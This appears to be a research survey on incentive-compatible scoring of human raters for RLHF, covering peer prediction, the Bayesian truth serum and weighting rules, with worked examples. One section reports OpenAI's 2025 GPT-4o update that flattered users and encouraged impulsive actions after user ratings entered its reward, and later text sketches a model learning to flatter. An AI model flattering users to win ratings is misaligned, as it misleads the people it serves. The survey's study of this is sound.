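Output agreement is the simplest way to score raters without an auditor. It pays two raters if they give the same answer about the same pair, so each rater does best by giving the answer she expects the other to give.

For example, suppose two kinds of pair are equally common. In a lopsided pair 90% of people prefer A, and in an even pair 50% do. Everyone knows these figures, but nobody can see which kind a pair is. A rater who prefers B can infer a 5/6 probability that the pair is even. She still expects 57% of the others to prefer A, so she is more likely to match another rater if she reports A.

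*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) credits Miller and co-authors with peer prediction, the first method that solves this problem for a single question. The organiser converts each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report and scores that forecast with a proper loss. In the example, a rater who prefers A should expect the next rater to prefer A with probability 0.76, and one who prefers B should expect it with probability 0.57. The organiser uses these numbers as the forecasts for reports of A and B. A rater who prefers B then expects a quadratic loss of 0.246 if she reports B and 0.282 if she reports A. The drawback is that the organiser has to know the figures for the whole population.

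Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removes that requirement by asking each person two questions: what they prefer, and how they think others will answer. An answer scores

ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions. In an even pair, B gets 50% of the answers against a predicted 32%, so reporting B scores 0.43. In a lopsided pair it gets 10% against a predicted 26% and scores −0.95. The rater who prefers B thinks an even pair is five times as likely, so she expects 0.20 if she reports B and −0.19 if she reports A.

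A fourth rule, from Dasgupta and Ghosh, adds a bonus if two raters give the same answer on the same pair and deducts the same amount if their answers to two different pairs match. The table shows the example's scores under all four rules. The entry for output agreement is the chance of a match, for peer prediction it is 1 minus the loss, and for the truth serum it is only the score for the answer itself.

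| Rule | Rater who prefers B reports B | Rater who prefers B reports A | Average if everyone is honest | Everyone always reports A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Peer prediction | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Bonus and penalty | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0 |

### Equilibria that reveal nothing

The last column of the table shows an uninformative equilibrium, in which the reports do not depend on what people prefer. If everyone else always reports A, no rater gains by reporting anything else. Under output agreement and peer prediction, raters earn more this way than by reporting honestly, without having to read the answers.

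The truth serum and the bonus-and-penalty rule pay raters less in the uninformative equilibrium than when they report honestly. If every rater always reports A, their answers match as often on different pairs as on the same pair, so the penalty cancels the bonus. Both rules still allow an equilibrium in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer, because the same answers match and the payments do not change. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Kong and Schoenebeck that no rule can pay more for honesty than for this swap unless the organiser already knows something about people's preferences.

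The swap seems unlikely to arise by accident because raters would have to coordinate the reversal. But they could all end up always choosing the first answer, or the longer one, just by sharing a habit.

### A rule made for comparisons

These rules do not fit preference data well. The truth serum needs many people to answer the same question, but developers rarely ask several people about the same pair. The bonus-and-penalty rule assumes that all questions are alike before anyone answers them. This is not true of comparisons, because someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z will probably prefer X to Z.

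Chen and colleagues use that link between comparisons. Suppose Ann compares answers X and Y, Ben compares Z and Y, and Cara compares Z and X. If Ann prefers X, she has some evidence that X is good and Y is poor. She should therefore expect Z to do better against Y than against X. The rule pays Ann, if she picks X,

- $2 if Ben picks Z and Cara picks X
- −$2 if Ben picks Y and Cara picks Z
- nothing otherwise.

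If she picks Y, the $2 and −$2 change places.

Suppose half of all answers are good, and raters prefer a good answer to a poor one 90% of the time and choose at random between two answers of equal quality. If Ann prefers X, Ben has a 58% chance of picking Z and Cara has a 42% chance, so Ann expects to earn $0.32 by reporting X and to lose $0.32 by reporting Y. If everyone answers at random, the average payment is zero.

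Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. The proof covers any model in which raters' judgments are noisy readings of a shared ranking, including Bradley–Terry. They also show that Ann maximises her expected payment by maximising the chance that the three reports fit into a single ranking. The rule needs a third answer to link each pair to other pairs, which can multiply the number of comparisons by up to six.

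The researchers tested the rule on data from 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of them would have earned a positive average payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. The researchers chose women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan, because they were likely to have similar tastes, but they report that the rule held up when they relaxed the selection. Nobody in the data had been paid by this rule, so the test doesn't show whether the payments would change what people report.

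The theory also assumes that raters work out the best strategy and stick to it. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) instead study raters who adjust their strategies based on past rewards. They show that honesty need not emerge even if every rater learns with no regret. The uninformative equilibrium suggests why. If everyone always reports A under a bonus-and-penalty rule, every strategy earns zero, so nobody has any regret. They also prove that under Correlated Agreement, a more general version of the bonus-and-penalty rule, raters do converge to honesty if their strategies depend only on past rewards and they eventually settle on whatever has earned the most. MWU with a fixed learning rate meets these conditions.

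### When the reward is weight

Peer prediction normally rewards participants with money, while the algorithms in this field reward them with weight. *Online Learning Using Only Peer Prediction* (2019) connects the two by replacing the outcome in the expert-advice protocol with a reference answer from peers, and studies when the algorithm still has low regret against the unrevealed outcomes.

Scoring raters against a reference can work when its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Suppose each pair has a right answer and the reference is right 80% of the time. A rater who is wrong a fraction x of the time then disagrees with the reference a fraction 0.2 + 0.6x of the time. Better raters still get better scores, but the gaps between them shrink to 60% of their true size, so the algorithm needs about 2.8 times as many rounds for the same regret per round. The method fails when raters share their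 mistakes. If most raters wrongly favour longer answers, the reference usually will too, and a rater who avoids the mistake will disagree with it more often. The paper warns that checking experts against the majority opinion favours those who predict the majority, and they may not be the best experts.

Competing for weight also changes the incentives, because one rater's gain is another's loss. Chen and colleagues exclude raters who want to reduce other people's payments, but raters competing for weight want to do this. If a rater's report serves as the reference for her rivals, she may gain by disagreeing with them. In the extreme case, where two raters serve as each other's reference, a mismatch penalizes both equally, so under WSU their weights never change and neither has a reason to be honest.

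Judging from how WSU works, one possible remedy is to split the panel into two groups. The operator would score each rater against someone in the other group and move weight only within a group, so no rater could affect her rivals' scores. But the weaker group would keep half the weight forever, and honesty would be a rater's best strategy only if the raters in the other group were honest. WSU gives a stronger guarantee when there are real outcomes.

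### The honest rater in a minority

Raters can disagree because one of them is careless, or because they want different things. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each labeller a separate reward function, so no label is right for everyone. Scoring raters against audits then rewards them for matching the auditor's taste. A truthful algorithm still elicits honest beliefs, but they are beliefs about which answer the auditor will prefer. A rater who prefers detailed answers but knows that the auditor likes short ones does best by reporting that the short answer will win.

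A rater loses weight if she reports her own preference where it differs from the auditor's. Suppose there are 50 raters with equal weights, and she is the only one who does not share the auditor's preference for short answers. The operator uses WSU with 2,000 audits, and she does as well as the others on every pair where length does not matter. Her weight falls from 2% to about 0.8% if length decides 1% of the audited pairs, and to about 0.0002% if it decides 10%. The regret guarantee still holds, because it compares the algorithm with the rater who agrees best with the auditor.

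When raters are scored against other raters, their pay depends on the crowd's taste instead of the auditor's. Suppose 30% of raters prefer the answers that the other 70% think poor. Under the payment rule for comparisons, if Ann is one of the 30% and knows it, she expects to lose about $0.13 per comparison by being honest and to earn $0.13 by reporting the opposite. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem for polarised preferences, giving the example of a buyer who wants the latest phone technology and whose payment depends on two buyers who want something cheap and reliable.

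Minorities do better under the truth serum, which Prelec designed to remove the bias towards consensus. Honest answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. In the earlier example, raters who prefer B expect 0.20 from honesty, while those who prefer A expect only 0.03. This result depends on how people form their beliefs. *Collective Revelation* describes the usual assumption that a person's taste for red or white wine comes from something like a coin toss, and that everyone knows the distribution of such tosses. Someone who prefers B then takes her preference as a sign that B is more popular than she had thought.

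A rater with a lasting, unusual taste does not fit that assumption. If everyone knows that 20% of people share her taste, the actual and predicted shares are equal, so she scores zero whatever she reports. If the others think the share is 25%, she scores −0.22 each time she answers honestly, while the majority's answer scores 0.06. The learning algorithm then gives her less weight because other people overestimate how many agree with her.

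An operator could reduce the penalty by scoring raters against people with similar tastes. Chen and colleagues have a version of their rule for social networks that rewards a person for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. They tested it on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, about 32% of whom listened to Lady Gaga. Honest reports of who listened to her would have earned $0.37 on average, and random ones almost nothing. An RLHF developer normally doesn't know which raters have similar tastes and would have to infer this from their past choices, which gives raters another reason to misreport.

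Another approach is to audit only pairs with a checkable answer, such as two programs of which only one runs. The scores would then measure care and skill rather than taste. But raters can often tell which questions have a checkable answer, so they would know which of their judgments counted, and the weights would give them no incentive to be honest about the rest.

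## How far do the results carry over to online RLHF?

The theory assumes that each expert's weight rises and falls with that expert's record, but standard RLHF has no such weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as pooling annotators' comparisons anonymously and training one model on the pool. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) says that current practice averages labelers' feedback with equal weights.

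When every comparison has equal weight, an annotator who judges 5,000 pairs has 100 times the influence of one who judges 50, however good either is. Researchers have proposed accounting for differences in reliability, mainly by choosing whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a survey, describes methods that send comparisons to the annotators whose expertise should help the reward model most.

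### Online RLHF as practised

Developers publish little about how often they collect feedback. Hao and Duan give a weekly cycle as their example, but the papers they cite for it date from 2022 to 2024. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness.

That figure comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which also explains how users' ratings entered training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's responses with a set of reward signals, and the relative weights of those signals affect what the model learns. An update that finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

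OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The ratings therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Both posts discuss weights for kinds of feedback, but neither describes weights for individual users.

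The episode also shows how much the choice of outcome matters. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the offline evaluations and a small trial with users looked good. If OpenAI had given its testers weights and scored them against users' ratings, those who objected would have lost weight, although OpenAI later concluded that they had noticed a real problem.

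### Do raters know about weight, and want it?

A truthful algorithm rewards honest reports with more weight, so it can influence only raters who know that their reports affect their weight and who want more of it. A user who clicks a thumbs-down icon probably doesn't know this or want more weight. Paid annotators come closer to meeting both conditions if a good record brings them more work or better pay. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where many workers lied on screening questions, for example about devices they owned, to reach better-paid tasks. This is evidence that people misreport facts about themselves to get work, but not that they misreport their judgments.

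*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule. Keeping the rule secret may therefore prevent some manipulation, but it also removes the incentive for honesty, since raters can't respond to a reward they know nothing about.

If raters don't care about weight, the bound on ordinary regret still holds because it applies to any reports, but the bound on belief regret holds only if the raters are honest for some other reason. Raters who care about how the model behaves are a harder case, because they gain from some lies even under WSU, and their best lie gets larger as the learning rate falls.

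Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a rater may have no belief to report. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the question. They say this is common for the value judgments that matter most in training. Truthfulness guarantees nothing about such answers, because the rater has no belief for the report to match.

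### What a hundred comparisons can show

Suppose 1,000 raters judge 100,000 pairs. If one rater judges each pair, each rater judges 100. The table shows the regret of the best known truthful algorithms, ignoring constants and factors of ln T, where K is the number of raters and T the number of pairs. It assumes that an outcome follows every comparison.

| Who judges each pair | Raters' horizon | Order of regret | Regret | Per pair |
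|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 raters | myopic | √(T ln K) | 830 | 0.008 |
| all 1,000 raters | forward-looking | √(KT) | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| one rater | myopic | √(KT) | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| one rater | forward-looking | T^(2/3)K^(1/3) | 21,500 | 0.22 |

A regret of 10,000 is a tenth of the number of rounds. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 loses 0.25 per pair, so the last row gives almost no guarantee. The figure of 830 is good, but it requires 100 million judgments.

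A hundred comparisons per rater are too few to rank the raters, whichever algorithm is used. If all 1,000 raters agree with the auditor 70% of the time and the auditor checks all 100,000 comparisons, the luckiest rater will still agree on about 84 of her 100, and any rule based on raters' records will reward her for luck. Distinguishing a rater with 75% agreement from one with 70% takes about 340 audited comparisons per rater, if the difference must be twice the standard error. For 1,000 raters that is 340,000 audits, more than three times the number of comparisons.

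WSU remains truthful for a rater who judges only a few pairs, as long as she cares about her weight in the next round. The regret bounds still hold, but they are too loose to be useful. They also compare the algorithm with an expert who took part in every round, which a rater who worked for one month did not do.

### Is the best single rater the right target?

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgment, provide independent evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the wider population. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. His distinction also helps show when regret measures something developers want.

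If the raters' role is to apply the designers' judgment on their behalf, the best rater is the one who agrees with the designers most. It is then reasonable to follow her and aim for low regret against her, and the designers' audits are the right outcomes to score raters against.

If raters provide evidence, a group can do much better than its best member. Suppose eight raters are each right 70% of the time, a ninth is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of the nine is right about 91% of the time. An algorithm that learned for long enough would put more than half the weight on the ninth rater and so be right only 75% of the time. Its regret would be low throughout, because regret compares it only with the ninth rater. The majority's advantage shrinks if raters share mistakes, such as a taste for long answers, and disappears if they all make the same ones.

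If raters represent the population, their influence should not depend on their accuracy, so it would be wrong to concentrate weight on one person even if the algorithm correctly identified the best predictor. The regret bound holds in all three cases, but it clearly measures success only in the first.

### Linked beliefs and a changing model

The exact guarantees for forward-looking experts assume belief independence, meaning that an expert learns nothing about other rounds from any one round. This won't hold for raters who judge similar pairs for weeks. If an auditor prefers the shorter answer today, a rater will expect the same tomorrow.

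The resulting lie can be large. Suppose a rater thinks the auditor is equally likely to prefer the detailed answer or the short one. If the auditor prefers the detailed answer, she will conclude that they share her taste and expect a quadratic loss of 0.05 on each later pair. If the auditor prefers the short one, she will have to guess on later pairs, with an expected loss of 0.25 on each. She wants to maximize her expected raw weight after 100 more audited pairs under MWU with η = 0.05. Over those pairs, her weight will shrink to about 78% of its current value in the first case and 28% in the second, so extra weight now adds 2.7 times as much to her final weight if the auditor prefers the detailed answer. Her best report is therefore 0.73 instead of 0.5, although it raises her expected final weight by only about 0.3%.

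WSU's guarantee for myopic raters holds even when their beliefs are linked and a rater thinks the others know something she doesn't, because the others' losses shift her next weight by an amount she can't influence.

Online RLHF also breaks the assumption that the events don't depend on earlier reports, because raters' judgments train the model that writes the next answers they judge. Komiyama and colleagues' regret proof for FPL-ELF relies on that assumption. The proofs for Hedge and WSU with averaged reports don't, so those bounds hold for whatever comparisons occur. But they only compare the algorithm with the best rater on those same comparisons, so they don't show how the trained model compares with the one that would have resulted from following that rater from the start.

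Regret can therefore stay low while training goes wrong. Suppose 30% of pairs at first contain one flattering and one candid answer, and only one rater reliably recognises the flattery. If her loss is 0.5 lower than the others' on each such pair, her average advantage is 0.15. If the developers train on the majority's choices and the model learns to flatter nearly always, perhaps only 2% of later pairs contain a candid answer. Her advantage then falls to 0.01, and she needs about 15 times as many comparisons to gain the same lead in weight. The other raters' regret grows more slowly too, because few pairs contain the candid answer they should have picked.

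A forward-looking rater also has a reason to lie to steer the model towards answers she is good at judging. Developers could weaken this incentive by mixing in pairs written by a fixed set of older models and updating the raters' weights only on those pairs. This is the exploration-separated design again, and it works only if raters can't recognise the old answers and if skill at judging them carries over to new ones.

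### Hao and Duan's mechanism

The most direct attempt to apply expert advice to online RLHF is Hao and Duan's. In their 2024 model, a system runs for T periods. In each period:

1. The current language model writes pairs of answers, and each of N labelers reports a probability that the first answer of each pair is better.
2. The system averages the reports by weight and uses the averages to train the model with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model.
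3. The system deploys the model, learns from customers' experience which answer in each pair was better, and multiplies each labeler's weight by 1 − α × average quadratic loss, where α is the learning rate.

This is MWU with several events per round. Hao and Duan prove that a labeler who wants the highest total weight over the run should be honest, and that regret is at most 3√((T ln N)/2).

The honesty result concerns raw weight, but a labeler's influence depends on her share of the total weight, and MWU is not truthful for labelers who want a larger share. This flaw is small at low learning rates, and switching to WSU would fix it for myopic labelers. The linked beliefs and the changing model are larger gaps. The proof assumes that a labeler's past reports don't affect her beliefs, but those reports help train the model that produces the answers she judges later.

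The regret bound is of little use if the weights are updated weekly. With 100 labelers, it falls below the loss of always reporting 0.5 only after 332 weekly updates, which take more than six years. The system could instead update the weights after every pair, but customers' verdicts would still arrive in weekly batches.

Hao and Duan compare their mechanism with a plain average and with the median report. They prove that both can have regret proportional to T by constructing a case in which one labeler is always exactly right and the aggregate is far off. Their simulation uses Reddit posts that a model has to summarise. The labelers' preferences and the correct answers are random numbers, so the simulation tests the weight update and not the quality of the summaries. With 100 labelers, the mechanism's regret per period falls towards zero, while that of the other two methods does not. No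 people took part, so the simulation also can't show whether the mechanism makes people more honest.

The assumption that customers reveal which answer was better is the weakest part of the model. A customer usually sees one answer, and her rating doesn't show what she would have thought of the other. Side-by-side tests do compare two answers, but users' preferences don't always show which is better. GPT-4o's users liked the update that OpenAI withdrew.

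The 2026 paper moves to problems where the truth can be checked. For example, navigation companies can later verify whether a road was congested, using nearly 40,000 sensors in California's roads. Hao and Duan say that generic crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification, which implies that the mechanism doesn't suit most preference data.

The paper also allows for mistakes in verification. If the recorded outcome is wrong with probability at most ε, the best report is within ε of the rater's belief, and the bound on regret per round rises by 2ε. For example, with a 10% error rate, a rater whose belief is 0.9 does best by reporting 0.82. But the result assumes that errors are independent of the raters' reports and independent across prompts, and both assumptions fail if customers consistently prefer flattery.

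Another result concerns newcomers. A more accurate rater who joins with less weight will overtake an established one, in expected weight, within

ln(ratio of their weights) / (α × difference in their average loss)

rounds. Hao and Duan call this quick, but with 50 raters and a run of 500 rounds, α is about 0.083. If the established rater has ten times the weight and a loss 0.05 higher, the limit is about 550 rounds, longer than the whole run.

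In the paper's simulation with five raters, the best rater has more than 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. If the platform hears from only one rater per round, the best rater has nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. But these raters differ in accuracy far more than real ones are likely to. The best is off by at most 0.1 on every pair, the second best by about 0.5, and the worst by about 0.8. If the best rater's loss per round were only 0.01 lower than the second best's, she would have about 1.3 times the second best's weight after 500 rounds.

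The 2026 paper also trains a real language model, GPT-2, which is small, to classify a radio channel as busy or idle. The "raters" are radio receivers that have different noise levels and no motives. Hao and Duan report large gains over the other methods, but they count the test questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model gets right, without subtracting those that the original got right and the trained model gets wrong.

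### Dropping the weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues study offline RLHF, in which labelers judge a fixed set of pairs before training. They use no accuracy weights and assume that labelers care only about the final model's behaviour. In one of their examples, policies have two features, and the first labeler values only the first feature while the second values only the second. Policy A scores 0.5 on both features, and policy B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If both labelers are honest, the total value of A is 1 and that of B is 0.75, so the developers choose A. If the first labeler claims to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the developers choose B. Her lie raises her own value from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the total from 1 to 0.75.

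They prove that, with k labelers, any exactly truthful method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value. Their alternative estimates each labeler's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. If policies can set each feature independently, a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating, as in the example of hospitals reporting treatment times.

Limited data weaken this argument, because errors in the estimates can move the median. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per labeler. The distance from the best policy is of order

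√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per labeler. With ten features and 1,000 labelers, the first term is 0.1, ignoring constants. Getting the second term down to 0.1 would take a billion comparisons from each labeler. The method suits a few representatives who each answer many questions better than it suits a large pool of annotators.

### The case for equal weights

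In the example with 1,000 raters and one rater per pair, learning the weights can add regret of order 10,000. Equal weights add the gap between the average rater's loss and the best rater's on each pair. If the average rater agrees with the auditor 70% of the time and the best rater 75%, the gap is 0.05 per pair, or 5,000 over the example's 100,000 pairs. Ignoring constants, equal weights therefore have the better guarantee unless the gap exceeds about 0.1 per pair. They also average out independent mistakes, give raters no weight to compete for, and work well when the raters are meant to represent a population.

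Wojtowicz and colleagues argue from incentives, assuming that each person's benefit from the model is a weighted sum of fixed features. Under that assumption, a random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and does what that person prefers, rewards honesty. Ordinary anonymous RLHF has the same average effect if raters always pick the answer they prefer and each rater's share of the labels is the same for every kind of question. In the simplest case, if 60% of raters prefer answer A, the model gives A 60% of the time, and a rater who lies only shifts her own share to an answer she likes less. The argument fails if developers train the model to always give the highest-scoring answer, since the majority then decides every question.

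Equal weights protect poorly against raters who click at random, but developers can exclude such raters without ranking the rest. Suppose a typical rater agrees with the auditor 80% of the time and a random clicker 50%. If the developers audit 20 pairs per rater and drop anyone with 12 or fewer matches, they will catch about 87% of the random clickers and lose about 3% of the typical raters. For 1,000 raters this takes 20,000 audits, a fifth of all comparisons. If raters give choices rather than probabilities and their beliefs about the pairs are independent, their best strategy is still to pick the answer they think the auditor will probably prefer, because another match can never hurt them.

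Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment on many prompts, so developers who filter annotators should check whose views they are removing.

### If developers do use weights

WSU's linear update is a better default than Hedge or MWU, because it removes the small incentive to misreport and its regret grows at the same rate. This advantage requires a proper score, an outcome that developers trust, and raters who care about their share of the weight in the next round. If raters plan far ahead, WSU is only approximately truthful, and the known exact alternatives learn too slowly for large panels.

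**Capped influence.** A limit on any one rater's share reduces the harm from a lucky or interested rater. A hard cap distorts incentives, because a rater who has reached it gains nothing from another good report and can still lose from a bad one. Mixing the learned weights with equal weights avoids this:

share = (1 − γ) × weight + γ/K.

With 1,000 raters and γ = 0.99, no rater's share can exceed about 1.1%. The mix is linear in the learned weight, so WSU stays truthful. Mixing adds little regret if raters are about equally good. For example, if the average rater's loss is 0.02 above the best rater's, mixing adds at most about 0.02 to regret per pair. It is a poor choice if a few specialists are much better than everyone else, and it does not prevent a large group with the same bias from skewing the results.

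Random audits provide the missing outcome if raters can't tell which pairs the auditor will check and the auditor's judgment is the one the developers want the model to follow. They are most useful when the panel of raters is small. If 20 raters split 100,000 pairs, 2,000 audits would check about 100 pairs per rater, compared with about two per rater on a panel of 1,000.

A low learning rate makes raters' weights change slowly, which limits how much a rater can gain from any one lie and how much weight she can gain by luck. This helps if raters mainly want weight. If they mainly want to change the model, they lose less weight by lying, so the developers need a cap on each rater's influence, a larger penalty for inaccurate reports, or raters with opposing interests. Careless raters also keep their influence for longer, so developers still need a way to remove them quickly.
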